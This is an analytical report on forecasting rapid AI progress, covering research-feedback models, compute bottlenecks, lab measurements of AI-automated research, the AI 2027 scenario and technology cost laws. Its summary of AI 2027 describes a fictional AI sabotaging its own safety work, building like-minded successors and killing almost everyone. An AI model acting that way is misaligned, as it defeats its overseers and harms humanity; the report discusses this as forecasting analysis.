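The growth rate of A, the efficiency of the software, is k × A^(−β) × R^λ, where k is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become as researchers use up the easy ones. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work.

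While people do the research, R depends on hiring and spending. If R stops growing, the growth rate of A falls, because each improvement makes the next one harder. According to Cunningham and colleagues, economists have found this pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has needed more and more research.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so growth accelerates if λ is greater than β.

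If λ − β is 0.2, each doubling of A takes 2^(−0.2), or 0.87, times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes about ten and a half months, and ten doublings take 5.8 years. The equation gives infinitely many doublings within 7.7 years, so it must stop applying before then. If λ − β is −0.2, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last, and ten of them take 20 years. AI does all the research in both cases, so automating research is not enough to produce an explosion.

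Forecasters can estimate the ratio λ/β, called the *return to research*, from past growth. If A has been growing at a steady rate, λ/β equals the growth rate of A divided by that of R. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which gives a return of exactly 1, on the boundary between acceleration and slowdown. But the estimates they collect of efficiency growth range from 1.5-fold a year, for the initial training of small models, to tenfold, for the whole development process. If effort tripled each year, the return could be anything from 0.4 to 2.1. The historical data therefore don't show whether fully automated research would accelerate.

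### Davidson's takeoff model

Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, built an early forecast around this loop in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He adopted the main assumptions of Cotra's *Biological Anchors*, including that human-level AI would take about 10³⁵ FLOP, and added the possibility that AI would help develop its successors. Readers can change his assumptions in Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

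Davidson measured takeoff from when AI could do 20 per cent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to when it could do all of them. Scott Alexander explains on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that "could" refers only to ability, so plumbing counts once an AI is intelligent enough to do it, even if nobody has built a robot to do the work. The model therefore leaves out most of the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise.

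The length of takeoff depends partly on how much more effective compute the second milestone needs than the first. Davidson had little evidence about this gap. The distance between existing AI and human-level AI suggested at most nine orders of magnitude, while differences in brain size between more and less able people suggested less than one. He used a distribution from one to nine, with most of the weight around four.

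AI helps cover that distance in two ways. Investors pay for more chips when they see impressive results, and AI does a growing share of the research on software and chip design. Alexander quotes an example of how large the second effect could be. If 20,000 researchers currently double the efficiency of software every two years, a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. Suppose a doubling takes a hundred times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years, by the time AGI arrives. Training an AI takes so much more compute than running it that a tenth of the chips used to train the AGI could run about 100 million copies. Those copies would do the work in two weeks, or perhaps a month to be conservative, if 100 million researchers can work together without getting in each other's way.

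In Davidson's central projection, AI goes from 20 to 100 per cent of jobs in about three years, and superintelligence follows within another year. By Alexander's account, his median date for human-level AI was 2043, against 2052 in Cotra's original model. That nine-year difference is much smaller than the twenty-year difference from correcting Cotra's growth rate. This makes sense because AI does little to speed up AI research until it can do a large part of that research, so the effect shortens the final years before human-level AI much more than the decades before them.

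Alexander was suspicious of the 2043 date because it was close to what people in the field already believed, and a forecaster with dozens of adjustable numbers may keep adjusting them until the answer looks sensible. He was less suspicious of the three-year takeoff, since there was no conventional view for it to match. Most of the changes he made to the model's settings moved the date but still produced the explosion. The website's "conservative" preset removed it, though, and he couldn't work out which settings were responsible.

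### Whether experiments hold AI researchers back

A hundred million AI researchers will not achieve much if they spend most of their time waiting for experiments. AI can write the code for an experiment in minutes, but running it requires chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about a tenth of its 2024 research compute on final training runs and most of the rest on experiments.

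Economists describe such bottlenecks with a number called ρ (rho), which measures how easily one input can replace another. In a simple version, labour L and experimental compute E count equally towards research effort:

R = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Suppose both start at 1, and AI then multiplies the labour while the compute stays the same:

| ρ | Research effort with 100 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
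|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3.3× | 4× |
| 0 | 10× | no limit |
| 0.5 | 30× | no limit |

When ρ is 0, the formula becomes the square root of L × E. Davidson used −0.5, because he thought that value fitted the most similar cases in economics. The takeoff he forecasts is still fast, partly because investors keep adding chips. With a fixed supply of chips, a ρ of −0.5 would cap the benefit of automating all the labour, however many AI researchers a company could run.

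In a 2025 report for Forethought, a research organisation, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that automated AI research could plausibly accelerate without any new chips, because better algorithms let researchers run more experiments on the chips they already have. This argument is convincing for experiments of a fixed size. It is weaker if researchers can only trust results from models nearly as large as the best ones, because the experiments then need more computing power as AI advances.

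In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to answer the question using data on how leading AI companies divided their spending between researchers and compute as the relative price of the two changed. Labour could easily replace compute in one version of their analysis, but hardly at all in another, which assumed that experiments had to grow with the size of the leading models. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers and the same compute, or with twice the compute and the same researchers.

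Training compute might be a bottleneck too. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence from Gundlach and colleagues that many algorithmic improvements help large models more than small ones. In an extreme case, capability might equal min(A, T) × T, where T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 lifts capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further to 1,000 has no effect unless T also grows. But researchers may have found improvements of this kind because they knew that larger computers were coming. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for improvements that don't depend on larger computers.

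AI may also be much better at some parts of the research than at others. If two processes each account for half the cost of training and AI can improve only one, then making that process free would still leave half the cost. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that pick the apples they can reach and leave the higher ones to people.

METR tested agents on one such task, speeding up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. Contributors had already made training 33 times faster through 82 successive improvements, according to The Decoder. METR estimated, very roughly, that each further percentage point of speedup took a person 16 hours and cost about $2,500. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on the contributors' work, and they made only small gains. Because the agents started from code that people had already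 optimised heavily, the test shows more about finding the harder improvements that remain than about AI research in general.

The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project published in December 2025, is one attempt to account for these limits. It divides progress into three stages. AI first automates coding, then automates *research taste* (the skill of choosing which experiments to run), and finally improves itself to superintelligence. Coding labour and compute together determine how many experiments a company can run, and taste determines how much it learns from them. If AI automates only coding, a shortage of compute soon limits progress. Better taste partly makes up for the shortage because researchers need fewer experiments to learn the same amount. The length of the last stage depends on whether taste improves faster than ideas become harder to find, which is the same question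 as with λ and β. Research taste is the model's most important input, but it is also one of the least certain because nobody has measured it well.

Epoch AI's GATE model, also from 2025, gives more weight to investment. It combines a compute-based forecast of AI with a model of economic growth. In the model, AI automates tasks, output rises, and investors use some of the proceeds to buy more compute. Investors can therefore relieve a chip shortage, although new factories and power stations take years to build. Because this loop depends on businesses using AI, slow adoption can interrupt it much more easily than it can interrupt a loop inside one company's software.

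### What companies report

Sarma and colleagues think that AI speeding up AI research is the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains, and that AI companies are best placed to track it. Outsiders mostly have to rely on what the companies choose to publish. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes these releases as patchy and concludes that it may be hard to detect or rule out an intelligence explosion in advance.

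Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, one of the more detailed releases, introduced an R&D Automation Index in September 2026. The index runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where it works without any human. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and at AL4 it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while someone supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that in August Claude had reached AL4 for 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

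Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. The index also doesn't measure speed. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because AI also helps with work it doesn't lead, or smaller, because staff may give agents projects that otherwise wouldn't have seemed worth doing.

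The amount of code written is an even less direct measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but discoveries may not have increased as much. The same publication has a more useful comparison of research decisions, in which Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. If this held up in everyday work, it would suggest that AI was beginning to acquire research taste.

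Anthropic also asked its staff how much more productive AI made them, and they reported a roughly fourfold gain with Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticizes the company for never making clear what it meant by this figure or how far it believed it. METR (2026) thought a staff survey used in an earlier Anthropic risk report provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its sample size and wording and because people are bad at estimating such effects. In METR's own survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. An earlier METR experiment found that AI from early 2025 made experienced programmers slower.

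By August 2026 Anthropic's own estimate was more modest. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company's risk report described AI as speeding up research significantly, but not yet doubling its pace. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

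The strongest evidence of acceleration is still the 1.9-fold speed-up estimated in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the margin of error is wide, roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that the estimate depends on models Anthropic had not released. With public models alone, someone could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. Including internal models is reasonable because they are the ones doing the research, but the comparison is fair only if METR dated all the models the same way. Dating older models by their release and newer ones by when Anthropic finished them would make progress look faster than it was.

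METR's figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's "not yet twice as fast", because Anthropic was estimating how much AI speeds up its research, while METR measured the growth in what the models can do, which also depends on the size of training runs. If training compute kept to its long-term trend of growing 4.5-fold a year, software progress sped up by more than METR's 1.9. Software that had been getting three to ten times as efficient each year would have had to improve two and a half to three times as fast as before to produce that figure.

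Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. But according to Mowshowitz, the result went against METR's expectations, which makes it less likely that its staff simply found what they were looking for. In May, Benjamin Todd had still thought that AI was probably not helping researchers enough to cause a large acceleration (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*).

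The evidence from OpenAI is more mixed. In September the company announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under human direction. Such a system still needs people to choose the problems and direct the work, so OpenAI could still be short of people who know which experiments to run. Ramez Naam also reads OpenAI's data as showing that reliable research work lags behind METR's trend, which is further evidence against a strong feedback loop there.

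Willison (2026) reproduces a chart in which the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. He suspects that staff gained access to GPT-6 Astra in late July, before its release. Researchers evidently find the agents useful, but the spending doesn't measure how much faster they make discoveries. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) recommend tracking spending alongside direct measures of progress and oversight, partly because AI might speed up capabilities work more than safety work.

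### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Even if AI has doubled the speed of research, the acceleration won't necessarily continue. Better tools could double researchers' speed once without raising it further. The acceleration sustains itself only if each improvement in AI adds enough research effort to produce the next, harder improvement at least as quickly.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much effort that would take. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. On their figures, a tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 points, so each extra point takes about 15 per cent more compute. If the return to research is 1, each point must increase research effort by at least 15 per cent for the loop to sustain itself.

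They then roughly calculated how much each point has actually added. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI did not clearly benefit engineers. If the fourfold gain that staff later reported were real, each point would have added about 9 per cent, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure an overestimate, so they conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seemed to be getting stronger. The gains of 1.4 to 2 times in METR's survey would imply only 2 to 4 per cent a point.

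This conclusion depends on uncertain estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency and research effort are growing. If algorithmic efficiency has been growing tenfold a year instead of threefold, the return to research is 2.1, and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent estimate. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months.

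The average since early 2025 could also hide a recent change. Suppose productivity rose to 1.25 times its original level over the first ten points and then to 4 times its original level over the last six. The average would still be 9 per cent a point, but each of the last six points would have added about 20 per cent, well above the threshold.

Another calculation makes the threshold look further away. If companies spend efficiently, the share of research spending that goes on running AI shows how much that AI contributes. Cunningham and colleagues multiply this share by a number between 0.15 and 0.3, which reflects the value of better models relative to more copies of the same model. Even with 0.3, running AI would have to take up about half of research spending for the result to reach 15 per cent. Nobody outside the companies knows the real share, and the range relies on a 2023 study of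 much weaker models.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, arrives at a similar threshold by treating the loop like an epidemic. An infection spreads when each case causes more than one new case. Likewise, AI improvements compound when each leads to more than one equally large improvement in the next generation, after allowing for the growing difficulty of research. Rapid progress doesn't prove that improvements are compounding, since a company can also speed up progress by spending more. And a loop that has just crossed the threshold may at first grow too slowly for anyone to notice.

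Burtsev's model also limits how fast the loop can run, because a better AI cannot help with research until someone has trained, tested and started using it. If each improvement leads to 1.5 more and a development cycle takes six months, the extra progress from the loop can double no faster than about every ten months, however much research goes on in between. With a three-month cycle, the limit would be about five months. A company that wanted to slow the loop down could therefore test each model for longer before using it for research.

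One company's figures may not be enough to find the threshold, because companies learn from each other. Suppose there are two companies, and each improvement at one leads, on average, to 0.7 further improvements at the same company and 0.4 at the other. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they could, because each improvement leads to 1.1 more in total.

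## Dated scenarios built on compute trends: AI 2027 and its predecessor

A *scenario forecast* is a detailed, dated story that its authors offer as their best guess at what will happen. Unlike a model of AI-driven research, which can also produce a date for superintelligence, it includes the spies, officials and worried employees who might change that date. The best-known examples come from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development. He wrote the first alone in 2021 and led the team that published *AI 2027* in April 2025.

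Defenders of the method think it teaches more than a curve of training compute or a set of undated scenarios. The curve doesn't show how a government would react if a rival stole its leading company's best model. A set like CFG's covers such reactions but gives no probabilities, so it is hard to show that it was wrong. A dated story has to specify what people do as well as what the machines can do, and a critic can point to the month where it stops being believable.

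### The 2021 essay

Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) more than a year before ChatGPT came out. He wrote a history of 2022, then wrote 2023 as if that history had happened, and continued year by year to 2026. He wanted to avoid the usual habit of choosing an ending and arranging events to reach it. For the cost of compute and the progress of algorithms, he mostly used Cotra's forecasts, though he expected somewhat faster progress and somewhat less spending.

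Kokotajlo's account of the technology has held up well. In his scenario, companies turn language models into chatbots in 2022, and people enjoy them but intellectuals consider them shallow. By 2025, developers care less about making models bigger than about making them run longer before they answer, which fairly describes reasoning models. In 2026, AI assistants finally become useful. Kokotajlo told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had simply kept asking what the obvious next step would be once the existing technology worked. He thinks he was lucky to get the exact years right.

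*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) graded 35 predictions from the scenario's first three years. Its yearly figures add up to 19 completely right, 9 partly right or ambiguous, and 7 wrong. The share that was completely right fell from seven of nine for 2022 to seven of sixteen for 2024. The grades are one reader's judgements, and the totals count easy and hard predictions equally.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call Kokotajlo's technical predictions "eerily accurate" but write that his social predictions overall did not even get the direction right. They report that Kokotajlo conceded this in a discussion with one of them. The passages on propaganda in Kokotajlo's essay support their criticism. In the essay, AI-driven persuasion and censorship spread through 2024, and by 2026 the internet has split into territories belonging to the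 Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Putin. A "Christian Coalition" has its own email client and payment processor. The essay also refers in passing to "Harris' election" in 2024, but Kamala Harris lost that year.

Kokotajlo told Collier that in 2021 many technology companies seemed to be moderating content in favour of the left. He expected them to continue, with help from AI, and conservatives to respond by building their own services. Instead, Elon Musk bought Twitter, and some of the companies moved towards Donald Trump. Part of the error therefore came from extrapolating a political trend that reversed within a few years.

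The essay did better on other social questions. It predicted a battle over chips between the United States and China, with export controls, although it placed this in 2024 and the controls came in 2022. It also predicted that hundreds of millions of people would talk regularly to chatbots by 2026. Kokotajlo says the real figure is in the billions, and uses this to dispute the idea that he overestimates how fast AI spreads. He admits that he expected new chip factories too soon. Narayanan and Kapoor's verdict seems right about propaganda and polarisation, but too harsh on adoption and trade.

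Some of Kokotajlo's technical predictions were also wrong. He thought developers would produce capable agents by training language models on games, starting with the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025. An AI played Diplomacy well in 2022, and developers trained the agents of 2025 on coding, mathematics and web research. He also imagined assistants that played video games with their users, but did not work out how much processing the images would cost or how little extra revenue the feature would bring.

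It is less clear how much this record should increase trust in *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's unfinished draft for 2027 had AI taking over that year, with a singularity by 2029. He later remarked that readers who expected no such events for twenty years had found the published part plausible. That part, which readers can check, ends just before the events that most people doubt. Kokotajlo accepts that *AI 2027* was in one way the harder forecast, because it looks fewer years ahead but covers more technological changes, including AI that learns continuously and entirely new designs.

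### How the team made AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the content of *AI 2027*, and Scott Alexander rewrote it to be more engaging. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. In early 2027 its AI comes close to automating all coding, and China steals the AI's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. AI then takes over the research and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. Staff notice signs that it is sabotaging work on its own safety. An employee leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down.

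If they vote to continue, the AI builds successors that share its goals, and companies and governments come to depend on them. In 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. If they vote to slow down, OpenBrain spends a few months switching to a safer way of building AI, and its next systems have the goals their developers intended.

Lifland told Filan (2026), in *50*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, where the main parts came from:

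| Part of the story | Main origin |
|---|---|
| Growth in compute | A forecast that the team completed early and copied into the story |
| Superhuman AI in 2027 | Kokotajlo's own median when the writing began; the timelines model came later |
| Gaps between automated coding, automated research and superintelligence | The writers' judgement, adjusted to fit the takeoff model |
| The AI's goals | A list of hypotheses, from which the team chose the one it thought most likely |
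| Government involvement | The team's judgement of the most likely course |

*AI 2027* depends less on its models than its long technical supplements might suggest. Lifland said the timelines and takeoff forecasts mainly explained the team's reasoning. Moving the central events by a year would have meant a lot of rewriting, so the later calculations changed the story only a little.

The writers drew on tabletop exercises for the politics. In these, groups of 8 to 14 people spend four hours acting out the arrival of AGI. AI Futures Project's *About Us* credits more than a dozen sessions before publication, with hundreds of participants, and comments from hundreds of readers. The exercise starts in the story's April 2027, just after the theft, because the team considers that the last moment "anywhere close to a robust prediction". The sessions then diverge widely. All have included cyberattacks,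 some have included an invasion of Taiwan, and a few have included a world war. The sessions are evidence of what their players, who have included AI researchers, congressional staff and journalists, believe governments would do.

The two endings of AI 2027 split on a human decision, as a scenario planner's would, but the vote only determines whether OpenBrain gets a few extra months. Whether a few months are enough to make a superintelligence safe is a technical question, and AI 2027 answers it by assumption. Filan read the text as treating the race ending as more likely, and asked why the team had included the other. Lifland answered that they wanted to show what success would require, and that they worried a single ending would make them look more certain than they were. The team also tried to write an ending with a much longer slowdown, but couldn't find a believable way for the governments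 to agree to one.

Writing the most likely event at each step also leaves out extraordinary events, even when at least one is likely over the whole period. If there is a 3 per cent chance of an extraordinary event each month, the most likely outcome in any given month is that none happens, but the chance of at least one over two years is about 52 per cent. Lifland thinks the team probably should have included more of them, although critics would then have had more improbable events to mock.

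### What a single story is for

Adding detail to a scenario lowers the probability that all of it will happen. If a scenario has ten independent steps and each is 80 per cent likely, the whole scenario has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. The result is the same for dependent steps if each 80 per cent is the probability of that step given that the earlier ones happened, as it would be in a scenario written one year at a time.

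A reader who estimates each step separately can make the opposite mistake of multiplying the probabilities as if the steps were independent. Lifland believes that an early date for automated coding makes a fast takeoff more likely, since both would mean that AI needs less compute than people thought. Suppose an early date and a fast takeoff each have a 50 per cent chance. The chance of both would be 25 per cent if they were independent, but 40 per cent if an early date raises the chance of a fast takeoff to 80 per cent.

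The authors accept that their story as a whole is improbable. As Lifland remembers it, they assigned a probability of only 10 or 20 per cent to the particular goals they gave the AI. But a conclusion can be much more probable than any one story that leads to it. For example, AI could escape human control without China stealing anything, and Lifland thinks the exact weapon hardly matters once everyone relies on a misaligned AI. If only four of the ten steps were essential, the chance of reaching the conclusion by this route would be 41 per cent, and other routes would add to it.

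Kokotajlo told Collier that stories complement ordinary probability forecasts. Someone who writes out each step may find a flaw in a future that had seemed plausible, or find that one that had seemed absurd is coherent. Two people arguing about "fast takeoff" may discover from each other's stories that they meant different things by it. Writing can also raise new questions. Kokotajlo started to think about what chatbots would learn to say about their own feelings only when he reached that point in his 2021 story.

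These are good reasons to write such a story, but weaker reasons for a reader to believe it. Tetlock's experts gave inflated probabilities after imagining detailed futures, and the planners that Phadnis and colleagues studied shifted their views towards whichever scenario they had worked on. *AI 2027* has had millions of readers, including Vice President Vance, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Many of them probably couldn't tell which steps were essential and which were there because a story needs details.

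One remedy is for more people to write scenarios. In 2021 Kokotajlo challenged anyone who mocked his errors to find an equally detailed forecast from the same year that had done better. AI Futures Project now offers $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario, and at least $250 to anyone who changes the team's mind on an important forecast. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) gives a critic's own predictions, including that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" at the end of 2027. That prediction already looks doubtful given METR's finding that AI caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, though much depends on what "meaningfully" means.

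### The argument over the timelines model

The most technical criticism concerns the model behind the date. AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* estimates when a company will have a *superhuman coder*, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. One of its two methods extrapolates the trend in METR's time horizons. The other estimates when AI will reach the top of RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks, then adds the time needed to get from doing well on a benchmark to doing the real job.

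In the first method, the shape of the curve matters enormously. The original version gave 45 per cent weight to exponential growth, 10 per cent to slower growth, and 45 per cent to *superexponential* growth, in which each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes d months and each later one takes a fraction f of the previous one, infinitely many doublings take only d / (1 − f) months. With d = 4 and f = 0.9, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. With f = 0.99, that takes more than 33 years. A handful of noisy measurements can't easily distinguish the two. (Lifland has the doublings depend on effective compute, not on the calendar, but the arithmetic is the same if the logarithm of effective compute rises steadily.)

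A superexponential curve can also make present ability almost irrelevant. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before (f = 0.9), going from a one-hour horizon to a working month of 167 hours takes about 22 months. Starting from 3.6 seconds, a thousandth as long, takes about 34 months. The lower starting point adds only a year, whereas with steady four-month doublings it would add more than three. Such a forecast depends mostly on the assumed rate of speeding up, even though it appears to rest on data.

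Lifland defends the superexponential curve because he expects AI eventually to beat the best humans at tasks of any length. Its time horizon would then be infinite, and he thinks a steady exponential is unlikely to jump suddenly to infinity. He also suspects that a system capable of a hundred-year project would need few new skills for a five-hundred-year one, while moving from one-minute to five-minute tasks requires learning many separate things.

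This is a reasonable case for expecting the curve to bend, but it doesn't give a date. When Filan asked why the horizon should become infinite in 2027 rather than 2053, Lifland called this perhaps the method's biggest limitation. He had set the curve partly by writing down how difficult each jump in task length seemed to him, before looking at what his answers implied, and partly by checking the fit with past data. He also expects success rates to start falling off more gently as tasks get longer, but admits that this doesn't seem to have begun. Fithian found that the jump to five-hour tasks is harder for AI than the jump to 30-minute ones. This gives no sign yet that longer jumps are getting easier, though it doesn't refute an intuition about projects lasting centuries.

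Critics of the second method object that people are bad at listing the gaps. In *Comments on AI 2027*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one complaint is that forecasters who close one set of gaps keep discovering more. A respondent replies that earlier benchmarks were obviously far from real programming work, so the old failures are a poor guide to this case. The respondent also concedes that people once thought a machine would need general intelligence to play chess, which is a good reason to be wary of any list of remaining obstacles.

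Lifland revised the model after outside criticism, and AI Futures Project reported that the changes lengthened his timelines "noticeably but not greatly". That December, the project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) made a larger change. It put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the original model had, largely because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. The critics were therefore right that the original dates depended on fragile assumptions. The same forecasters produced both sets of dates within nine months, which also shows how much a date can depend on the choice of model.

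### What the authors predicted, and how it has gone

According to a footnote in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025), the scenario shows something like the forecasters' *mode*, the single most likely year, and their median dates were somewhat later. It is therefore only partly right to say that they "predicted 2027". A forecaster can consider 2027 the most likely year, at 15 per cent, and still put the median in 2031. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the writing began but later by publication, and Lifland's was around 2031. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* carried the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) gives a simpler version, quoting Kokotajlo as predicting AI agents better than humans at everything "by the end of 2027 or so".

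In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario with events. For each number they estimated how fast reality was moving relative to the story, and the average came to about 65 per cent. Their main results were uneven:

- The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, was supposed to rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025. It reached 74.5.
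- OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, against a forecast of $18 billion for the leading company. Its valuation reached $500 billion about four months late.
- Growth in compute was mostly on schedule, although they doubted that anyone had run a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5.
- METR's 80 per cent time horizon was moving at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of their model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error.

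Seven of the fifteen predictions concern compute, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category to stop compute from dominating the result. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75 per cent, and their median is 84 per cent. Sarma and colleagues recommend comparing influential models with events in this way, but want people independent of the forecasters to do it. Lifland and Kokotajlo chose the measures and graded their own predictions, though they published the error in their own chart.

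At 65 per cent of the predicted pace, the takeoff that the story places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in compute and staff moves it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The calculation assumes that events will unfold as they do in the story, only more slowly, but some already differ. The story gives OpenBrain a three-to-nine-month lead over its rivals, while Lifland and Kokotajlo put the real gap between the top American companies at two months or less. A company with a lead that short would lose it if it paused for as long as OpenBrain does in the slowdown ending.

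The lowest grade was for *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up research on AI software. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of what uplift had been in early 2025. The grader added that, since the grading, revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario and valuation had roughly caught up with it, so a later average would probably be higher.

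In AI 2027, research that uses AI is 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026 as research by humans alone. METR's central estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models have improved since October 2025 is coincidentally also 1.9, but it compares recent progress with the progress before it. Still, it is hard to argue that the scenario is far behind schedule on the measure that matters most for its plot.

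The evidence on task length is less favourable. On AI 2027's central trajectory, AI should manage coding tasks of about three working weeks at 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026. That is far longer than the tasks METR can reliably measure, and in October OpenAI's agents still failed most of the company's four-to-eight-hour research tasks. The gap is large, although OpenAI's result isn't a direct test because research is harder to check than coding.

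At the time of the grading, Kokotajlo's median forecast for fully automated coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Kokotajlo expected superintelligence about one year after that milestone, and Lifland about two. Both had moved their forecasts later over 2025 and doubted there would be enough evidence, even by the end of 2026, to say with confidence whether takeoff would begin in 2027.

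The team presents its next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, as a proposal rather than a forecast, and Kokotajlo describes it that way to Rodriguez and Cox (2026). In it, the United States and China agree on a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions and spend the years until 2040 making superintelligence safe. It is a normative scenario like those Gaston Berger wrote for French planners, and it depends on the sort of long international slowdown that the team had been unable to make believable in *AI 2027*. Even with the slowdown, only 8 per cent of Americans in the scenario have paid work by the mid-2030s.

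## How accurate trends, experts and scenarios have been

Kokotajlo's 2021 essay was more accurate about technology than about politics, and *AI 2027* predicted that events would move about 1.5 times as fast as they did. But two scenarios by one forecaster can't show whether trends or expert judgement generally predict technology better. To find out, researchers need many forecasts made with the same method, and outcomes to compare them with. They have this data for the cost of manufactured goods such as solar panels and industrial chemicals, with some records going back decades. They have much less for AI, so conclusions about AI forecasting depend heavily on how well the evidence from those goods applies to it.

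### Moore's law and Wright's law

In its general form, Moore's law states that the cost of a technology falls by the same percentage every year:

cost = C₀ × e^(−mt)

Here C₀ is the starting cost, t is the number of years and m is the rate of improvement. Time is the only input, so the law does not account for how much anyone invests.

*Wright's law* relates cost to experience instead. It is named after Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of building aeroplanes in 1936. If x is the total number of units that manufacturers have ever made, then

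cost = B × x^(−w)

where B and w are constants. Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). Scaling laws for language models have the same shape, with training compute in place of production and loss in place of cost.

Batteries show how the two laws are related. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition*, a 2025 paper on electric lorries, finds that battery costs fall by 28 per cent with each doubling of cumulative production, which makes w about 0.47. Production has grown by about 60 per cent a year, doubling roughly every 18 months, so Wright's law implies that costs fall by 20 per cent a year. Extending the trend in past prices, without using production data, would give the same answer. If cumulative production grows as e^(gt), Wright's law turns into Moore's law with m = w × g.

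The laws give different forecasts only if the growth rate of production changes. If growth in cumulative battery production slowed to 10 per cent a year, Wright's law would predict that costs fall by only about 4 per cent a year, while Moore's law would still predict 20 per cent. Under Wright's law, people could speed up progress by building more, provided that experience causes the fall in cost. But the causation could also run the other way, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

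### Testing the laws on past data

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six such laws on 62 technologies, mostly chemicals, hardware and energy, with 10 to 39 years of annual data for each. It used *hindcasting*, which means fitting each law to the data before a given year, forecasting the costs of later years, and comparing the forecasts with what happened. It repeated this for other starting years.

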